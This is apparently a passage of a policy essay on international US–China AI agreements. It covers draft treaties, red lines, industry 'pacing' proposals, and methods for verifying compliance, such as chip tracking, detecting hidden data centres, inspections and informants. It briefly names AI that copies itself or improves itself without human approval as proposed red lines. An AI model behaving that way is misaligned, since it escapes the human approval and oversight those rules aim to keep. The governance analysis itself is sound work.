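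Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) set out the full version of such an agreement in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Compute would only determine which models need scrutiny, and government testing institutes would set the threshold. These institutes would examine each model above it several times during training, with access to its inner workings. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government concerned would have to make the developer pause. Auditors would also check the developer's security and risk management. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and would need both the United States and China to join.

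This arrangement suits two governments that disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, because neither gives up much on the day it signs. The dispute comes later, when an institute wants to stop a company from finishing a valuable model. The evidence will probably be ambiguous. Britain's institute has said that tests cannot certify that a system is safe. Scholefield and colleagues report that tests may not establish danger either, because a model that answers difficult questions about biology may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon.

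The institutes may not be independent enough either. Security rules may let each one closely examine only models from its own country, so each would decide whether its own country's companies must stop. Each government would have a reason to find its own models acceptable, and the other would have to trust its judgement. China also had no single national institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although five organisations shared similar work.

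### Statements and red lines

The superintelligence statement of October 2025 asks for a ban without describing how it would work. The Future of Life Institute organised it, and more than 50,000 people had signed by the time AI Safety Newsletter reported on it. The ban would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The second condition is unusual because it would let the public keep the ban in place even if scientists thought it was no longer necessary.

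American politicians still make this demand. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari did so in November 2026 when she shared an essay by Alexandr Wang, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* and now Meta's chief AI officer. Wang found it "hard to imagine" that people could control a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. But he asked researchers to change course and build technology that leaves people more autonomy.

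The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or that people must never do with it. Governments are far from meeting that deadline. The proposed examples include AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance and AI that copies itself. Such red lines prohibit behaviours or uses, so they can leave most research unrestricted. But a developer may not discover that a model can copy itself until after training it.

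No Chinese institution appears to have published a draft treaty comparable to MIRI's. Chinese scientists have instead issued joint statements, such as the five red lines agreed in Beijing in 2024. Participants at a later meeting in the same series, held in Shanghai in July 2025, asked governments to set red lines that others could verify. These statements show that some eminent Chinese scientists would accept firm limits, but Beijing has not adopted any of the statements as a negotiating position.

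### The industry's own proposals

The 2026 proposals come from the companies building the technology. On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking Washington to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). According to Willison, it had 1,324 signatories by early August, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Amodei also signed it.

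The letter's signatories want the tools to be ready in case a slowdown ever becomes necessary (Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026)), but they do not ask for a pause. They acknowledge that no laboratory can realistically slow down alone (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). OpenAI helped shape the wording, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the result. Their endorsement required little of them, since the letter commits nobody to anything. Still, every stricter proposal would need the same tools, and a government could fund them without first deciding whether to slow down.

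Amodei went further in his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the Indian news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and finally cooperating with other countries. Anthropic promised to take the first step on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. The dispute over chips is an obstacle to cooperation between countries.

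| Proposal | What it forbids | Who must join | Who enforces it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; some AI research | United States and China first, then all countries | Both governments, by force if necessary | When alignment has a long record of success |
| Conditional treaty | Continuing to develop a model that testers find too risky | At least the United States and China | Each government at home | When testers accept the risk |
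| Superintelligence statement | Developing superintelligence | Not specified | Not specified | With scientific consensus and public support |
| Red lines call | Listed uses and behaviours | All governments | Left to negotiation | No end stated |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet | An international effort that Washington supports | Nobody yet | No limit to lift |

### Objections to a ban

A ban would give up large benefits. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using existing models and that their technical body could exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other safe projects, even above the compute limit. This answers only part of the objection, because patients would still get some new drugs but would miss any that a much better general model would have discovered.

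Whether a halt lasting decades is worth it depends mostly on the risk. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, and I agree. But in a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more, so a government could easily find experts who think the risk is lower. If the risk were a tenth of a per cent, such a halt would be much harder to justify.

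Critics also object that a ban favours whoever leads. Under the MIRI draft, American companies would keep their better models, and the limits on chip research would make it hard for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia. Yet according to the paper, the agreement also "cedes the U.S. technological lead", because neither country could train anything new at the frontier. The draft also contains a concession that China would value highly. Sales of AI chips between members would normally be approved, which would reverse current American policy, though sales of chipmaking machines would still need the consent of both countries.

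This bargain is more balanced than a simple freeze, though each government could still feel cheated. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk on the treaty proposal, also responds to American objections by arguing that if the United States raced ahead of China, its lead might give it only a couple of months to solve every safety problem.

The agreement could also concentrate power, because governments would track researchers and watch data centres, and the two strongest countries would decide what everyone else may build. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They are right if someone can soon build a superintelligence and make it obey. Otherwise, the world would have accepted new surveillance to prevent a concentration of power that was not coming. Giving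 governments only narrow powers and publishing the rules would reduce the risk of the agreement concentrating power in the United States, but would help less in China, where nobody can vote the government out.

Nobody knows how much compute is dangerous. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, sets its threshold at 10²¹ FLOP. The campaign group PauseAI prefers a threshold 10,000 times higher, 10²⁵, which is also the level at which the European Union's AI law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Scher and colleagues choose a low limit of 10²⁴ because setting it too high could be an irreversible mistake, and they let the technical body change it. That is reasonable for a government that already fears superintelligence, but it gives a sceptical one no reason to accept that number over any other.

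States outside the agreement would continue developing AI. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States and China stopped, another country would catch up in about two years. They propose denying chips to countries outside the agreement. This could work for a while, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Beijing's claim to Taiwan would make it hard for Taiwan to sign, but Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The plan is weaker against a country that already has chips and nuclear weapons, such as Russia or India, because the United States and China would be reluctant to bomb its data centres.

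### Narrower deals that could come first

Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical six-stage path. In the first stage, the two presidents would promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. Full limits on training would come only in the fourth. Three other deals would address superintelligence more directly.

The two governments could require human approval before AI carries out AI research. This would avoid most of the cost of a ban, because companies could keep selling and improving their products, and the governments would not have to guess how much compute is dangerous. The idea also has some Chinese support, since one of the Beijing red lines is that no AI should improve itself without human approval. A ban on all AI assistance would come too late because, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI models already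 produce most of the code at major AI companies. The rule could instead reserve certain decisions for a named person, such as starting a large training run, changing a model's training method or giving an agent more computing power. These decisions would need to be few, because an employee who approves a hundred requests a day would be no better a safeguard than an officer who approves targets every 20 seconds.

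They could also agree on security standards for model weights. Scholefield and colleagues find this requirement in many proposals, because a thief could remove a model's safeguards and train it for attacks. Neither country would need to trust or inspect the other, since each gains from protecting its own models even if its rival does not. But each government wants to keep spying on the other's laboratories. A standard aimed at criminals and disloyal employees would let them avoid discussing that espionage. It would also have to exempt models that companies publish deliberately, as most Chinese developers do, so it would burden American companies more.

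Notice of very large training runs would be the easiest of the three to write down. Scher and colleagues put it in their second stage. The two countries would not have to settle where danger begins, because a badly chosen threshold would produce too many or too few notices without stopping anyone's work. China has experience with such arrangements. It agreed with Russia in 2009 to exchange notices of ballistic missile launches, and it told the United States before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

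A notice of a training run could give its size, its starting date and the company responsible, and leave out the model's design. The rival would still learn something about who is ahead, though it probably knows much of this already from satellite images and company announcements. Washington would first need a way to find out about the runs itself. Biden ordered companies to report any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, but Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

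## How could each side check that the other complies?

Neither country could check today that people really control the other's military decisions. Better technology would help only a little, because checking would mean inspecting software that no army wants to show a rival. Limits on training large AI models would be easier to verify, because training takes thousands of specialised chips. Researchers think a few years of serious work could make such limits verifiable. The smaller the data centres each side can detect, the lower the limit could be.

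### Promises about military AI

A software update can change how a weapon behaves after inspectors have checked it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls this the software update problem. Suppose American inspectors find that a Chinese missile battery fires only when an officer presses a button. That evening a technician loads a different program, and the battery now fires on its own, though its launchers and radars look the same as before. Forbidding updates would solve the problem, but armed forces update their software often and would not agree to stop.

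A command post is even harder to check, because the equipment looks the same whether an officer studies a recommendation for ten minutes or approves it in seconds. Inspectors who watch during a quiet period learn little about how officers act in combat.

Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of serious effort. They think some checks are technically possible, but that armies would refuse them because almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it. An earlier survey, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), left the detection of forbidden uses, such as AI in nuclear systems, to future research.

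The easiest partial remedy is for the two sides to exchange doctrine, the written rules on which officer approves what. Doctrine shows only what a government tells its officers to do. But a government that handed over a false version would have to train thousands of officers on the real one and hope that none of them talked.

Demonstrations would add a little evidence of compliance. One side could invite the other's officers to an exercise and show that a drone breaks off its attack when the operator withdraws permission. This would show that the off-switch exists, but not that the wartime software will respond to it. A stronger demonstration would show that the AI cannot fire the weapon because no circuit connects the two, or that the onboard computer is too weak to run the weapon without a human. The side giving the demonstration could change the hardware later, but a second inspection,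 an informant or captured wreckage might reveal the change. It could also keep the same hardware and have a distant computer send the firing signal instead of a person.

Logs would help after an incident. Each command post would record what the software recommended, who approved it and when. Every day, each army would compute one short code from all its records and send it to the other side. The code would reveal nothing about the records, not even how many weapons were operating, but changing a single character in them would produce a different code. If a drone sank the wrong ship, the army operating it could hand over the relevant part of the log, and the other side could check it against the code.

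A log showing that one officer approved 40 strikes in ten minutes would be useful evidence about human control. But the code proves only that nobody altered the log after sending it. The army could have recorded false approvals or left some weapons out, and it might refuse to hand anything over during a war. Harack and colleagues think even a check years later might deter some misuse.

The most reliable rules would cover things each side can see for itself. In the SALT II treaty of 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that bombers carrying long-range cruise missiles must look different from similar bombers without them, so that each side could tell them apart in satellite images. A modern equivalent would be a promise not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft, boats or submarines. That would rule out weapons such as Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone.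 Another rule could keep armed drones a fixed distance from the other side's crewed ships, which could detect a violation by radar. Such rules cover only a small part of what Bessent described after Shenzhen, but each side could enforce them without reading the other's code.

### Following the chips

The idea of verifying AI development through its chips owes most to Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Shavit proposed tracking chips from the factory, having each one occasionally record its work, and inspecting a random sample of them. Later researchers have mostly tried to fix the plan's weaknesses.

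Tracking chips begins with manufacturing and sales records, which show how many exist and who bought them. This is feasible because few companies are involved. TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed.

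The argument is weaker for China, which increasingly makes its own chips. American inspectors would have to enter Chinese factories, and Beijing would want the same access to American ones. Records can also be wrong. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip that TSMC had made for another Chinese company.

Tracing chips through records can be slow even in a friendly country that lets American agents in, as the case of Megaspeed shows. Investigators suspect the Singapore company of diverting Nvidia chips. According to The Korea Times, the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. American agents and Singapore police visited the company's sites and interviewed the businesswoman at the centre of the case. In November 2026 the criminal investigation was still open, and Singapore and Malaysia were still looking into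 whether servers had gone somewhere other than their declared destination.

A chip can also help prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a coded question that only that chip can answer, and measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. The test doesn't show what the chip is computing, and it fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key or keeps the chip offline. Nvidia developed optional location software in 2025. The Chinese government is suspicious of such features, and its internet regulator summoned Nvidia that July to explain alleged tracking and backdoors in a chip made for China.

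Video tours are cruder but already available. An auditor can direct an employee with a camera through a data centre and ask to see particular chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes such tours as relatively established but relatively invasive, and suggests using export controls to try out methods that a later AI agreement would need. But a government that first encounters these tools through American export controls may not want them in a treaty.

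Many chips are already unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace most of the rest, but about a million to remain untraced. Most of those probably belong to small companies with nothing to hide, but a million chips would be enough for a thousand secret data centres with a thousand chips each.

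### How large a data centre could a country hide?

An H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a reference, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. It draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers, networking and cooling. The table shows what different numbers of these chips could do. Its two limits are 10²⁴ FLOP, as in the MIRI draft, and 10²⁶ FLOP.

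| H100 chips | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Could a country hide them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kW | 5 years | 500 years | Easily |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 29 days | 8 years | Probably |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 3 days | 9½ months | Perhaps, with deliberate effort |
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 7 hours | 29 days | With great difficulty |

(The MIRI draft's own figure for 16 chips is two years, because it assumes a speed that an H100 can reach only with less precise arithmetic.)

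The last column mostly follows Koopmanschap and Barten. A data centre can be recognised by its cooling equipment, because all the electricity it uses turns into heat. A site with 10,000 chips needs cooling towers or chillers that are conspicuously large for a building of about 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel. A hundred chips fit into a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

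The researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a program to spot data centres in satellite images. It found every one above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four smaller ones. This is one small study, and intelligence agencies may do better, but he didn't test the program on data centres that a government had tried to hide.

Where power companies cooperate, electricity records can help find secret AI data centres, which use a lot of power at a steady rate. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories do too, so the records are better for identifying possible sites than for proving what they are. A government could also keep a secret site out of the records by giving it its own generators.

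In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined whether a country could hide a data center on the seabed. They found that powering and cooling 100,000 H100 chips there would be feasible, and that sensors would probably not detect the heat except in calm, shallow water. Repairs are the main obstacle. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the run had an interruption about every three hours, and technicians cannot easily replace a cable inside a sealed steel capsule. Construction would also be conspicuous, since it needs shipyards that can build pressure hulls and some of the world's 60 or so cable-laying ships. Teague and colleagues think a country that cheated would be more likely to build underground or inside a building that looks like a factory.

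Either side could also cheat by spreading a training run over several small sites. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to train one model across many data centres with little loss of speed. In that case, ten hidden sites with 1,000 chips each would together pass 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, and none of them would stand out.

A limit of 10²⁶ is much easier to enforce than one of 10²⁴, because a single hidden site with 1,000 chips would need eight years to break the higher limit but only a month to break the lower one. Enforcing the lower limit would depend almost entirely on knowing where the chips had gone.

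### Checking what a declared data centre does

In a known data centre, verification begins with the owner declaring which chips will train a model, for how long and with how many operations. Inspectors can then test these claims, since the declaration alone doesn't prove compliance.

The easiest test is to compare how much computing the chips could have done with how much their owner declared. Ten thousand H100s working for 30 days perform about 10²⁵ operations. If power meters show that they worked all month, but the declared jobs add up to only 6 × 10²⁴, the owner has to explain the difference. The meters cannot show whether the declared jobs were the real ones, and the owner could blame the gap on inefficient software.

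Shavit proposed a way to test the declaration itself. During training, each chip's memory holds part of the model's weights. At random moments, the chip would save a copy of those weights and compute a short code from the copy, like the code for military logs. The developer would keep a transcript of the whole run, including the training data, the settings and the weights at various stages. When inspectors examined a chip, the developer would have to produce the transcript of a run that generated the weights behind the chip's code. Inspectors could then rerun parts of the training to check whether the transcript was genuine. A genuine transcript would show the run's size and the data used.

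The plan has several unsolved problems. Repeating a training run does not give exactly the same weights, so inspectors need a way to tell small hardware errors from fraud. The same chips do other work, such as climate modelling, and nobody has a reliable way to distinguish that work from AI training. Hundreds of thousands of chips sold by 2023 may lack the necessary security features.

The plan also requires both countries to trust the chips. An owner with unlimited access to a chip can tamper with it, although that usually leaves damage an inspector could find. The manufacturer is a bigger worry because, as Harack and colleagues point out, nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. China would have to believe that Nvidia had hidden nothing in its chips, and the United States would have to believe the same of Huawei.

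Separate monitoring devices would avoid much of this problem. A network tap, for example, copies or records the data passing between chips, and analysts compare it with what the owner declared. The tap can use older, simpler electronics that both countries could examine or build together. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record everything that passes between a data centre and the outside world without needing a processor that both sides trust. Analysts would still have to work out from the records whether the owner followed the rules.

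If ordinary inspectors did that work, it would expose trade secrets. Harack and colleagues suggest that the two countries jointly build and guard a neutral data centre to do it instead. The developer's data would go in, an agreed program would check it against the codes, and only a verdict would come out. Some chips can already process data without revealing it to the machine's owner, a feature called confidential computing. It is unclear whether this feature could withstand Chinese or American state hackers, who are the most likely attackers.

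### Inspectors and informants

Inspectors can check serial numbers, look for tampering and make sure nobody has bypassed the monitoring devices. They need to examine only a random sample of chips. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a month-long illegal run. If each chip saves a record about once every ten days, as Shavit assumes, inspectors need to check about 240 chips for a 90 per cent chance of finding an incriminating record. If the run used only 100 chips, they would need to check about 2,400.

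Shavit estimated that finding runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP among ten million chips worldwide would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the IAEA had for nuclear sites in 2021. The guarantee of detection covers only runs at least twice as large as the limit. By the same method, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 2,300 inspectors, and perhaps twice as many now that the world has 20 million chips. An agency of that size would be large but not implausible. However, inspectors could only sample chips they know about.

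Employees may know about the others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, recommends rewarding and protecting whistleblowers and interviewing staff. Both methods need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

The chance that someone reports a secret project depends on how many people know about it and how willing they are to talk. In a hypothetical project known to 500 people, if each has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 92 per cent. That falls to 22 per cent if only 50 people know, or if 500 know but fear makes each of them ten times less likely to talk.

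People in China would probably be more afraid to inform, because leaking state secrets there can bring a death sentence. American AI employees already criticise their companies often in public. Beijing would therefore learn more from American informants than Washington would from Chinese ones, and Washington would have to make up the difference with inspections or spying.

Baker and colleagues count six largely separate layers of evidence: chip features, network taps, other sensors (such as power meters), whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If each independently had an even chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it 98 per cent of the time. But a determined government could weaken several layers at once by moving the work to a secret military site with a small, carefully chosen staff.

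### Why a fixed cap gets weaker

Better algorithms gradually weaken any cap on training compute. If the computing power needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year, after three years it is 1/27 of what it was. A legal training run of 10²⁴ operations would then produce a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations when the treaty began, more than the usual estimate for training GPT-4.

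To keep the same models out of reach, the parties would have to lower the cap to about 3.7 × 10²² operations. A secret run of that size would take only 37 H100s running for a month and draw about 52 kilowatts, too little for any satellite to detect. Chips also become more efficient. If their work per watt rose by a factor of 1.6 each year, the same run would need only 13 kilowatts after three years. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the cap falls, searching for hidden sites will fail before tracking new chips or monitoring known ones does.

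The speed of this decline is uncertain. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI and their colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Over three years, that range implies a reduction of about 6-fold to 150-fold. Amodei of Anthropic guessed in January 2025 that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year, or 64-fold over three years.

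A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT suggests that a cap might last longer. They examined an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and found that most of the gain appeared only in large models. For small models, they could account for less than a 100-fold improvement, or about 1.5 times a year. A low cap would limit developers to model sizes where progress has been slower.

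If a cap on training stopped companies from building larger models, they would put far more effort into making small ones efficient. They could also let a finished model spend longer on each question, which improves its answers and does not count towards the cap. It is safest for negotiators to assume that the cap will have to come down every year and will eventually fall below the smallest training run inspectors can detect.

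### How long would it take to build?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) divides verification methods into those governments could use now and those still in the laboratory. The first group includes trade data, power monitoring and physical inspection. The second includes some of the tools a treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips, proof that a model came from a declared training run, and hardware off-switches.

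| Method | When governments could use it | Main work remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records, site visits, power monitoring | Now | Agreeing on access |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Soon, with little preparation | Protecting people who talk |
| Network taps and other added devices | First devices perhaps within months; wide use in a few years | Making them hard to fool |
| Confidential computing | Already in some chips | Testing it against state hackers |
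| New features built into chips | Several years | Designing them, then replacing older chips |

The estimates in the last three rows come mainly from Harack and colleagues, who expect rules on data centres to be verifiable within a few years "if serious efforts are made". Many of them work on verification, so they may be optimistic about it. Efforts so far have been modest. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, published by the engineering company Amodo after the industry's July 2026 letter, describes pilots on individual racks of chips. Amodo was testing network taps and the recomputation of declared work on one rack of Nvidia H200s. The startup Lucid Computing was running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. Adversarial testing is the right way to find weaknesses, but a rack is far smaller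 than a data centre of 100,000 chips.

Cost estimates are scarcer, and no full public budget for such a system seems to exist. Inspectors would cost relatively little. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites worldwide for roughly €150 million a year, and even ten times that would be a tiny fraction of the hundreds of billions of dollars that American technology companies spend on data centres each year. Hardware could cost far more. Replacing a million older chips that inspectors cannot trust, at about $30,000 each, would cost $30 billion, which is a strong reason to prefer devices that owners can add to existing machines. Monitoring that slowed every chip by 1 per cent would also waste computing power equivalent to about 200,000 chips worldwide.

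The United States and China could begin testing verification methods before they agree on any limit. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists visited each other's nuclear test sites and measured an explosion at each to compare their methods. The results helped the two governments settle the verification rules for a treaty they had signed in 1974 but had not ratified. An equivalent test for AI could use one rack of Nvidia chips and one of Huawei's, with engineers from each country trying to defeat the other's monitoring devices.

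### Would intelligence services be enough until then?

Governments already spy on each other's AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed deterrence through sabotage, think large projects are easy to spy on. Harack and colleagues accept that spies can find out a great deal, but doubt that they can reliably follow everything a rival's data centres compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats intelligence as one useful layer of verification whose effectiveness is unclear.

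Which of them is right depends on the rule being checked. Satellites and informants would probably reveal a new 140-megawatt data centre during construction. They could also help check compliance with an agreement to announce very large training runs, since hiding one would mean hiding a project that hundreds of people knew about. It is much harder to find out whether a known data centre is training a forbidden model or serving ordinary customers. That requires a source inside the company or lasting access to its computers, and a routine security update could end that access.

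Secret evidence is also awkward to use. If Washington accused Beijing of a banned training run, it would have to either show how it knew, and perhaps lose the source, or ask other countries to take its word. Many would refuse after the false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. Relying on spies would also give each government a reason to oppose better security at the other's AI companies.
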